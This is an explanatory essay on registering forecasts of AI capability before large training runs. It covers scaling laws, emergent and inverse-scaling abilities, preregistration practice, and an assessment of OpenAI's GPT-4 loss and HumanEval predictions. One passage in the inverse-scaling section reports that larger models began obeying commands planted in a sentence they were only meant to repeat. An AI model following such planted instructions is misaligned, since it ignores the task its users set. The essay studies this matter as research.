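# Registering capability predictions before a large AI training run: the practice, its track record and its limits

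## What is predicted, and what counts as registering a prediction

Some companies and research groups that train large AI models write down in advance how well they expect a model to perform, then compare the forecast with the result. Most of these forecasts are based on small, cheap models that the developer builds in the same way as the large one. One reason for forecasting is that a very large model costs too much to train several times with different settings, so its developer chooses the settings using small models and has to hope they also work for the large one. An accurate forecast is a sign that they do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), on one of the models behind ChatGPT, adds that a developer who knows roughly what a model will be able to do can make better decisions about its safety and release.

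People outside the company, by contrast, want to know how far developers can foresee a model's abilities before they build it. To judge that, they need to know when the developer made the forecast, because a curve drawn before the result can look identical on a chart to one fitted afterwards.

### Training runs, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training run is one continuous effort to set those values. In pretraining, the first and usually general stage, the training program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). The model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's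 judgements of the model's answers guide the parameter updates. A growing share of the improvement in AI systems now comes from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international review of the science.

Developers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, gives the usual rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest model in the Marin project's Delphi family has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. The rule gives 9 × 10^22 FLOPs for that run, close to the 10^23 listed on the same page. A model with 1 billion parameters would use the same 10^23 FLOPs if it were trained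 on about 17 trillion tokens. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOPs in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about one in ten (taking the geometric average), and a loss of 1.6 means about one in five. Forecasters normally measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not train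 on, because a model can partly memorise its training text.

Users care about whether a model can do things like write a program or answer a chemistry question, rather than about its loss. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for instance, consists of short Python programming problems, and GPT-4 solved 67 percent of them. A developer can try to forecast the loss, the benchmark score or both. Loss is easier to forecast, and the standard method starts with it.

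### The basic scaling law

When a developer trains a series of models by one recipe and increases only the compute, the loss tends to fall along a regular curve. A formula that someone fits to such a curve is a scaling law. The basic one is

L(C) = aC^(−k) + c

Here L is the loss at the end of training and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove (many sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect predictor would often be unsure). The other term, aC^(−k), shrinks as compute increases. The coefficient a scales this term and depends on the units of C, while the exponent k sets how fast the term shrinks. Extrapolation relies on the fact that doubling the compute multiplies this term by 2^(−k), whether the run is small or large.

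Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs and measures losses of 3.2, 2.4 and 2.0 (all invented numbers). The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If the formula holds, another hundredfold increase will halve the drop again, to 0.2, so a run of 10^24 FLOPs should end at a loss of 1.8. The remaining drops (0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on) add up to 0.4, so c is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. Since 100^(−k) = 1/2, k is about 0.15, and with C in units of 10^18 FLOPs, a is 1.6. The extrapolation factor, which is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, is 100.

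Suppose the third model had come out at 2.02 instead of 2.00. The two drops become 0.8 and 0.38, the forecast for the big run rises to 1.84, and the estimate of c rises to 1.68. An error of 0.02 in one small model has moved the forecast by 0.04. Real errors can be larger. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected data on 485 pretrained models and found that a model's random starting values alone can shift its loss by up to 4 percent. They regard an error of about 4 percent as the best that a scaling law typically achieves. Li and colleagues point out that there is also no agreement on how large an extrapolation factor to trust.

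### What a registered prediction has to fix

AI developers borrowed the idea of registration from fields such as psychology and medicine, which has registries of clinical trials. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, define preregistration as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing the outcome, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry. They want to stop researchers from mistaking "postdiction", an explanation of results they already have, for prediction. In AI training, a prediction is registered if it states the measure and the conditions, and its maker fixes it in a dated record before anyone could know the outcome. To be useful to others, it must specify the model and its recipe, the measure and test set, the elicitation method, the predicted value with its interval, the date, and what happens if the developer changes or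 abandons the run.

The recipe comes first because a scaling law describes one family of models, which share an architecture and a data source and differ only in size and amount of training. Small departures from the recipe can matter a lot. Choshen and colleagues mention that Pythia 6.9B exists in two versions because its developers corrected inconsistencies in their code, and the losses of the two versions differ by 40 percent.

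A prediction is hard to prove wrong if it doesn't specify how it will be measured. "The model will be much better at programming" can hardly fail, since some programming test will show a gain. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of measure can matter on the same data, using a study of how widely social media posts spread. A model could tell with close to 100 percent accuracy whether a post would reach ten re-posts, which few do. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the more flattering result. The record should therefore name the exact text on which the developer will measure loss or, for a benchmark forecast, the exact tasks and scoring rule.

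Elicitation means the prompting, tools, further training and thinking time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on HumanEval with no worked examples in the prompt, and on grade-school mathematics with five examples and written-out reasoning. A forecast of "the score" that doesn't specify the elicitation could refer to several different scores. The 2026 paper *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* closes this gap about as fully as possible. It locks the exact prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before any data exist, and its test program stops if the company's server returns a different model version. Locking the prompts for a model that does not exist yet involves a trade-off, because the prompts that suit it best may not exist yet either. A developer could register one fixed set-up for the forecast and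 report any better score separately.

The prediction should also include a numerical range, because without one readers can't settle whether a miss of 0.03 was a success. A range that the result could easily have missed is a stronger test than a vague direction, a point that *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* makes about preregistered claims in general. But the range must be wide enough to reflect the uncertainty of extrapolation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, show with simulated data that the usual statistical intervals are too narrow when the predicted run lies beyond the compute range of the fit.

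Large runs seldom go exactly to plan, so the record needs a rule for changes. When Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the team cut the batch size (the amount of text per update) at step 18,500 because it had different hardware, and raised it again at step 21,010. Unless a rule settles beforehand whether a forecast for the original settings still counts, the answer will tend to depend on how the forecast turned out. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of small training runs, offers a workable model. It keeps its predictions in a frozen document with dated amendments underneath. Each prediction ends as passed, failed or unscoreable, and an unscoreable one can never become a pass later. The same treatment would suit abandoned runs, whose forecasts otherwise disappear with them.

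A detailed form makes omissions less likely. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 preregistrations written on a detailed form with 53 written on a nearly blank one. The detailed form left researchers less room to adjust their analysis later, but neither form eliminated it. Two readers of the same preregistration agreed on how many hypotheses it contained in only 14 percent of cases.

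### How early the record is, and who can see it

The most demanding time to register a prediction is before the run starts, when only smaller related models exist and the forecast cannot use the result. In 2026, the Marin team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a run of 10^23 FLOPs (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

Once a run is under way, the developer can watch the loss fall. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the start and states that it used no partial results, which outsiders have to take on trust. The later a forecast is made, the more its value depends on such trust. Choshen and colleagues found that a third of a run is generally enough to estimate its final loss. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests language models as forecasters of training runs. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the settings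 and early loss curve of a very small Marin run. Its forecasts of the later losses were off by 0.045 on average, against 1.24 for repeating the last reading, and all eight results fell inside its 80 percent intervals. A forecast made partway through a run can therefore be accurate and still show very little about whether the developer could have predicted the result before the run began.

A developer can also register a prediction after training but before the evaluation. By then the developer knows the final loss, and perhaps scores on similar benchmarks, so the forecast requires much less extrapolation. It can still test whether the developer understands how loss relates to a particular ability, provided nobody has already run the evaluation. *Natural Ungrokking* takes the right kind of precaution by setting aside models from three random seeds that nobody has evaluated, inspected or plotted.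 People do not automatically observe such precautions. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students work through a form with one part to complete before training and another before testing. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data in ways that could make the performance estimate unreliable.

In a backtest, the analyst uses only older or smaller models to "predict" a result that already exists. This takes few resources and is a legitimate way to compare methods, as long as nobody presents it as a forecast. The analyst has to choose an equation, which small runs to leave out, how to count parameters and a fitting procedure, and Li and colleagues show that such choices change the fitted law. Someone who can see the answer may stop adjusting these choices when the curve passes through it, even without intending to mislead.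 Registering the plan helps little at this stage. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, note that the dates on existing data cannot show whether the plan came before the analysis, and that a researcher can easily backdate the plan. It is better to wait for new models, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) does. After trials on 14 existing models, it fixes the whole protocol on March 25, 2026 and then applies it to six models that came out later.

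A sufficient reason to register training forecasts early is that a late forecaster has more information about the result and more choices it could influence. Advocates of preregistration often add that people who know a result come to believe they expected it all along, but the evidence for this argument is weak. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, found no relation between preregistering and this bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a correlation of −0.01 among 351 researchers presenting conference posters.

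Registering a prediction before a training run helps outsiders only if they can check when it was registered. The table shows what they must still take on trust at each stage, depending on who can see the record.

| When the developer fixes the prediction | Nobody outside sees the record | A trusted third party sees it | Everyone sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | The date, the wording, and that there were no other forecasts | That the third party checked when the run began | When the run began, unless the training logs are public too |
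| Before the run ends | The same, and that the forecaster ignored the loss so far | That the forecaster ignored the loss so far | That the forecaster ignored the loss so far |
| Before the evaluation | The date, the wording, and that nobody had run the test | That nobody had run the test, unless the third party controls it | That nobody had run the test in private |
| After the result (a backtest presented as a forecast) | That the result was unknown, which is false | How many fits the analyst tried; the third party can expose the false date | How many fits the analyst tried; anyone can see that the result came first |

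Developers who want to keep a forecast confidential have some options between secrecy and full publication. The registry of the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation, lets researchers hide a plan for up to four years, and a public notice remains if they withdraw it, according to the Center's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*. Another method is commit and reveal, in which the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast now and the text later, so that anyone can confirm that the two match. The fingerprint is worth little unless it is held outside the developer's organisation. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, keeps fingerprints and file dates in the project's own repository and describes them as local records, "not a third-party registry".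 A fingerprint also doesn't show how many other forecasts the developer has sealed. A developer could seal ten different forecasts for one run and reveal only the most accurate, so the registry also has to list every sealed forecast, including those the developer never reveals.

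## 2020 to 2022: loss became predictable, abilities did not

A developer can only forecast a large run from small ones if the small models behave like the large one in some measurable way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that they do when the measure is loss. The OpenAI team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the embeddings (a table that turns each token into numbers). They then measured how the loss depended on the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C. As long as the other two were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in each. For parameters it was

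L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponents were 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, and some of the trends covered more than seven orders of magnitude. With N fixed, the shape of the network hardly mattered: the team could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss. Progress along these curves is expensive, since an exponent of 0.050 means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. But a developer could now work out roughly what the extra compute would buy.

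These formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so they must fail at some scale, and Kaplan and colleagues calculated where. Beyond about 10^24 FLOPs, the compute law gives a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text such a run would use. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, though their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about a third of that compute the same year, by the rule C ≈ 6ND.

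### A smooth law that gave bad advice

The laws also seemed to show how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. Developers did much the same. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

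That was far too little text for models of this size, according to Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. One was to trace the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute. Another was to fix the compute at nine levels, vary the model size at each, and look for the size with the lowest loss. They also fitted a formula to the final losses:

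L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. At a fixed C, a larger model shrinks the second term but leaves compute for fewer tokens, which raises the third. The loss is lowest when these two effects cancel, at αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since C = 6ND, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, model size and training text should grow at about the same rate.

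The three methods gave similar exponents for model size (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46), compared with Kaplan's 0.73. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore make the model roughly ten times larger and train it on roughly ten times as much text.

DeepMind tested this with the budget it had spent on Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs. The methods gave 40 to 70 billion parameters as the best size for that budget, so the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 percent and did better in 51 subjects. The forecast was impressive because the method with fixed compute levels required extrapolating by a factor of about 190. However, Hoffmann and colleagues published the prediction and the outcome together, so the forecast was not registered.

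Researchers still disagree about why Kaplan's exponent was so high. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and normally falls over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all models and used readings from partway through to stand in for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the readings overstate the loss that a short run with its own full schedule would reach. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt Kaplan's set-up and corrected it step by step. Their exponent started near 0.88, Kaplan's figure before an adjustment for batch size. It fell to 0.70 when they counted the compute in the model's last layer, to 0.60 when they corrected the warm-up at the start of training, and to 0.52 when they tuned the optimiser (the algorithm that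 makes the updates). The last step worked without any decay in the learning rate, which counts against Hoffmann's explanation. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, got close to Kaplan's 0.73 from Chinchilla's own law by simulating models as small as Kaplan's and leaving out the embeddings, which are a negligible part of a large model but can make up half of a very small one.

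Whatever its cause, the flaw in their recipe was not visible in the curves, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from their trends even at the largest scales they tried. A developer who followed the recipe might have forecast the loss of a 280-billion-parameter model accurately and still built a model four times too large for its compute budget. An accurate loss forecast is evidence that a run went as its recipe implied, but the recipe can still be poor.

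Hoffmann's rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, has held up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 percent, and that the ratio stays near 20 under all three. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) dispute the paper's narrow confidence intervals, one of which runs from 0.454 to 0.455. Fitting a scaling law to too narrow a set of models is also still a risk. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests laws fitted to models that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Kaplan's formula explained on average only 50 percent of the variation in loss, and Hoffmann's 78 percent.

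### Abilities that appeared abruptly

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide large changes in what models can do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. The smaller models' results gave little reason to expect that last figure. Gopher's MMLU scores rose similarly, from under 30 percent for every version below 6 billion parameters (guessing gives 25 percent) to 60 percent for the full model.

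A model can improve abruptly at three-digit addition without visibly bending its loss curve, because loss is an average over an enormous range of text and such sums are a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their impression from experience was that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

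Other abilities improve steadily enough to extrapolate. When the same team used language models to recommend films, the error fell smoothly as model size increased. The trend implied that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system. Such an estimate is useful when deciding whether to pay for a larger model.

Forecasters also have to think of an ability before they can forecast it. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this task, and the researchers think nobody should use them for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent on the same data for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system.

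A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the jumps the name they still have. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Two of their many examples show how hard it was to say where a jump would come:

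- On a benchmark of short sums, mostly with three-digit numbers, GPT-3 stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23, so the threshold depends on the family of models as well as on the task.
- Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected its design and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs without that change.

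The evidence shows only that flat scores can't be used to predict when they will rise, and some other measurement might predict it. On six emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still close to chance. They could not use this to predict where the jump would come, and later researchers have offered competing explanations. Also, PaLM's two largest versions differ about eightfold in compute, with no version in between, so even a fairly gradual improvement would look like a jump.

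### Tasks on which larger models do worse

With emergent abilities, larger models at least do better, as expected. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize* describes a $250,000 prize pool and suggests that such tasks are often a sign of an alignment failure, meaning that the model's behaviour departs from what people want.

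*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the contest's results. Entrants could check their tasks on GPT-3. The organisers then also tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting quirks of one model family. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, largely because the tasks did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in real use.

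In one winning task, models had to complete a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to end it with the familiar "fonder". Another task tested an inference: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. In most model families, the small models correctly judged the conclusion valid almost every time and the large ones almost never did. But the correct answer to every question in that set was "yes", so the small models may have tended to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

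For a forecaster, the reversals are worse than the declines. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the eleven tasks, falling scores rose again in sufficiently large models, and OpenAI later reported a similar recovery with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues use the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?" to explain how this can happen. A small model answers at random. A larger one associates beagles with dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it is reliably wrong, and a still larger one may handle both. They also found the opposite reversal on a task in which the model must repeat a sentence without obeying any command in it. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOPs and then declined, as the models began to follow the planted commands.

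The contest can't show how common such tasks are, because entrants deliberately searched for them. But even a few reversals show that a trend in small models may reverse in a large one.

### Why publish a prediction?

A developer can make forecasts privately, so publishing them needs a separate justification. Perhaps the most natural is that other people need time to prepare. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that if governments know before training how capable a model should be, schools, universities and retraining services can get ready for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model could do harm during training or while its developer uses it internally, so tests just before release may come too late. But the abilities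 for which people most need a warning may be among those that appear abruptly. A curve like GPT-3's for addition would have given very little notice. A confident forecast that a dangerous ability will be absent could even leave people less prepared than no forecast.

Forecasts can also expose a faulty run. Ganguli and colleagues describe how developers use scaling laws to do this. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, they look for faults that grow with scale, such as rounding errors, bad data or hardware problems. In *Turning compute into intelligence*, a 2026 Air Street Press interview, Ted Moskovitz describes related work at Anthropic, where the Science of Scaling team runs experiments to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run. Developers probably value this benefit most, but they get all of it without publishing anything. A missed forecast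 also doesn't prove that the run is faulty, because the scaling law may be wrong.

Publishing a prediction beforehand also protects against hindsight bias, the reason Nosek and colleagues give for preregistration in general. Hindsight is a problem in Ganguli's and Wei's papers, which plot the scores of finished models, so readers can't tell which jumps would have contradicted a forecast written down beforehand. However, registration doesn't make a benchmark better, so a developer could accurately predict the score on a poor one and learn little. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about Hofman's proposal, acknowledges that preregistration doesn't guarantee construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

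A score well below the forecast might also mean that the testers have failed to bring out what the model can do. This argument seems to have no prominent advocate, though there is some evidence for its premise. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, adding a single worked example to the prompt made all the falling curves flat or U-shaped. McKenzie and colleagues got more mixed results with other models, and on a rounding task the extra examples made every model they tested perform worse. A low score is weak evidence of poor testing in any case, because a faulty run or an overconfident forecast would produce the same shortfall. Testers who reach the predicted score may also stop there, even if the model could do better.

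Outsiders could use forecasts to hold a developer to account. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that a developer that predicts its models badly is less credible when it says they are safe. A regulator could then demand more thorough testing before allowing a release. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* would have AI companies report capability and compute to the government before, during and after training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* suggests checking such reports against scaling laws, which link compute, data and expected capability, so a figure that doesn't fit the others would stand out. Most of this requires only a confidential report to an official, which suits developers who want to keep their methods secret. But if a poor record brings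 extra scrutiny, developers have an incentive to forecast what is easy to predict, such as loss, and to say nothing about the abilities that worry outsiders most.

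## 2023: OpenAI registers predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year into the argument about abrupt abilities. With it, the company published two forecasts it had made from much smaller models, one of GPT-4's loss and one of its success at short programming problems. OpenAI described the programming forecast as registered, and said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before training future models.

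OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 came out of a two-year project to rebuild its training software, which the company describes in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*. It trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the new system, fixed some bugs, and then trained GPT-4, which it calls its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance. The technical report's credits list two co-leads for capability prediction.

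### The loss forecast

OpenAI used the scaling law described earlier, with a constant for the irreducible loss, and fitted it to small models trained by the same method as GPT-4. It measured the loss on its own internal code, because the company had plenty of it and had kept it out of the training data. In a 2025 OpenAI video, quoted and annotated on the web page *GPT 4.5*, the speakers still considered the internal code their best test, since a model trained on most of the internet may have seen almost any public text. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, and the forecast is for loss on code, not on ordinary prose.

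OpenAI states that the small models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. The natural reading is that the largest model in the fit used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, since the launch announcement has simply "10,000x less compute". Taken literally, "at most" would instead set a minimum for the small models' compute and leave the largest model's compute unknown. On the natural reading, OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 10,000, about fifty times the factor in DeepMind's forecast for Chinchilla.

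When extrapolating that far, the choice of formula can matter more than small errors in the measured losses. In the invented example from the first section, three small runs ended at losses of 3.2, 2.4 and 2.0, and each hundredfold increase in compute brought half the improvement of the one before. A run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest would end at 1.7. An error of 0.02 in the third loss would change this forecast by about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for a forecast at 100 times the compute. The difference is small because the curve is flattening. A power law without the constant, drawn through the last two runs, would give a loss of 1.39 instead of 1.7. OpenAI took the version with the constant from research it had published in 2020, so it is unlikely that someone picked the formula to suit GPT-4's result.

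OpenAI reports that the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". On its chart, the curve fitted to the small models extends to GPT-4's point, at a little over 1 bit per word. (A loss of 1 bit would mean that the model gave the correct next word a probability of one half, again as a geometric average.) But OpenAI doesn't give figures for the predicted loss, the actual loss or the uncertainty in the prediction. Readers can see that the error was small on the scale of the chart, but they can't tell whether it was small compared with the error OpenAI expected.

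### The programming forecast

HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the model a description of a short Python function, and a program then runs the model's code against a set of tests. GPT-4's published score of 67 percent is the share of problems it solved. OpenAI forecast a different quantity, which it calculated from the pass rate on each problem, meaning the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests. It found that, approximately,

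−mean(log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

where C is the training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is over a group of problems. The left side resembles a loss, except that it measures the probability of getting a whole program right instead of a single token. It falls towards zero as the pass rates approach 100 percent.

The logarithm makes progress visible while the scores are still very low. Suppose a small model solves each problem in a group 1 percent of the time, and a model with a thousand times the compute solves each 10 percent of the time (these numbers are again invented). Both might look like failures on an ordinary chart of scores, but the left side of the formula, using natural logarithms, has halved from 4.6 to 2.3. If another thousandfold increase in compute halves it again, to 1.15, the pass rate will be about 32 percent. A forecaster who looked only at the scores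 would see the ability appear rather suddenly, while one who looked at the logarithms would see it improve at a steady rate. This was one way to predict a jump while scores are flat, a problem that Wei and colleagues had left open.

The method cannot predict abilities that small models lack entirely, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is minus infinity when the pass rate is zero. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 37 percent chance of failing all of the next 10,000. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It suspects that the same relationship holds for all of HumanEval, but it had no way to check this for the excluded problems.

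Performance on individual problems was too erratic to forecast, since it can get worse as models grow. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how well the smaller models had done. It then fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If each small model used a tenth of the compute of the next one up, the whole series would use about 0.11 percent of the large run's compute.

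OpenAI plotted the result for one group, the third easiest, which has 23 problems according to the chart's title. GPT-4's result was almost on the predicted curve. OpenAI describes its forecasts for the other five groups as almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest problems, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI didn't plot these five groups or report the size of the miss, so the published evidence covers about a seventh of HumanEval.

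OpenAI does not explain why the method did worst on the easiest problems. One possible reason is that the formula has no constant term, so it implies that a model with enough compute will solve every problem every time. Suppose that in an easy group of 25 problems, one has an ambiguous description and GPT-4 passes it only half the time. That adds 0.69/25, or about 0.03, to the left side of the formula. The addition is small compared with a forecast of 1.15, but if the forecast is 0.02 and the other problems match it, the result is more than double the forecast. Another possible reason is that OpenAI sorted the problems by the small models' results, so the easiest group would tend to include some on which those models had done unusually well by luck, making the forecast too optimistic.

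Even a perfect forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate would not determine the benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have the same average pass rate as two problems with 50 percent each, but their average logarithm corresponds to 30 percent rather than 50. This figure can never exceed the average pass rate, so a perfect forecast would give a lower limit for the score on that group of problems. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had "successfully predicted the pass rate" on part of HumanEval, which a reader could easily take to mean that it had forecast the 67 percent score.

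### A downward trend that GPT-4 reversed

OpenAI also reported a case in which extrapolation would have failed: hindsight neglect, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize. The model reads about a bet someone took and how it turned out, then has to judge whether taking the bet was a good decision. Accepting a 90 percent chance of losing $500 for a 10 percent chance of winning $10 is a bad decision, even if the person wins. In the prompt's worked examples, good decisions always turn out well and bad ones badly, so a model can wrongly learn to judge decisions by their outcomes.

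OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presents this as evidence that some abilities are still hard to predict, and reports no forecast for the task. The comparison includes older models from before the company rebuilt its training software, so changes in how the models were trained may account for part of the reversal. Still, a developer who trusted the trend in its own smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

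The error was welcome because GPT-4 improved at a kind of reasoning people want it to do well. If the task had measured a harmful capability, the same trend would have led people to underestimate the risk.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI says it registered the programming forecasts "before training completed, using only information available prior to training". It could therefore have registered them as late as the last day of training, when it would have had a nearly finished model to try on the same problems. Outsiders must rely on its word that no such results affected the forecasts. The loss forecast seems to have the better date, because OpenAI made it shortly after the run began, though the company applies the word "registered" only to the programming forecasts. The launch announcement says that OpenAI predicted the loss "in advance", but the prediction preceded only the end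 of the run, not its start.

OpenAI doesn't say where or when it registered the forecasts, or whether anyone outside the company saw them. It also withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The compute axes on its charts are scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can't check the extrapolation factors. OpenAI doesn't explain its forecasting method in detail either, which makes it hard to copy. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) points this out in introducing its own attempt to predict what models will know before they are trained. The table compares what OpenAI published with what a registered prediction should specify.

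| | Loss forecast | Programming forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Model and recipe | Same method as the small models; size, data and compute secret | The same |
| Measure and test set | Loss on OpenAI's own code, which is secret | Mean log pass rate on groups of public problems; no list of which problems are in which group |
| Elicitation | Not applicable | "Some large sample budget" of unstated size |
| Predicted value and range | A curve on a chart, with no range | A curve for one group out of six, with no range |
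| When OpenAI fixed it | Shortly after the run started | At some point before the run ended |
| Rule for changes to the run | None given | None given |

HumanEval is public, so an outsider could at least have tried to repeat the second measurement. But OpenAI ran its standard benchmarks on the pretrained model, and the version it sold to customers had also been through post-training. The outsider would have been testing a different model and would not have known which 23 problems to use.

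It is also unclear how many forecasts OpenAI made. It claims to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance and calls the HumanEval pass rate "one such metric" among the more interpretable ones. The results of any others are unknown. By contrast, *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* reviews forecasts that a member of the public had posted online in February 2023, a month before the release, so anyone could count them.

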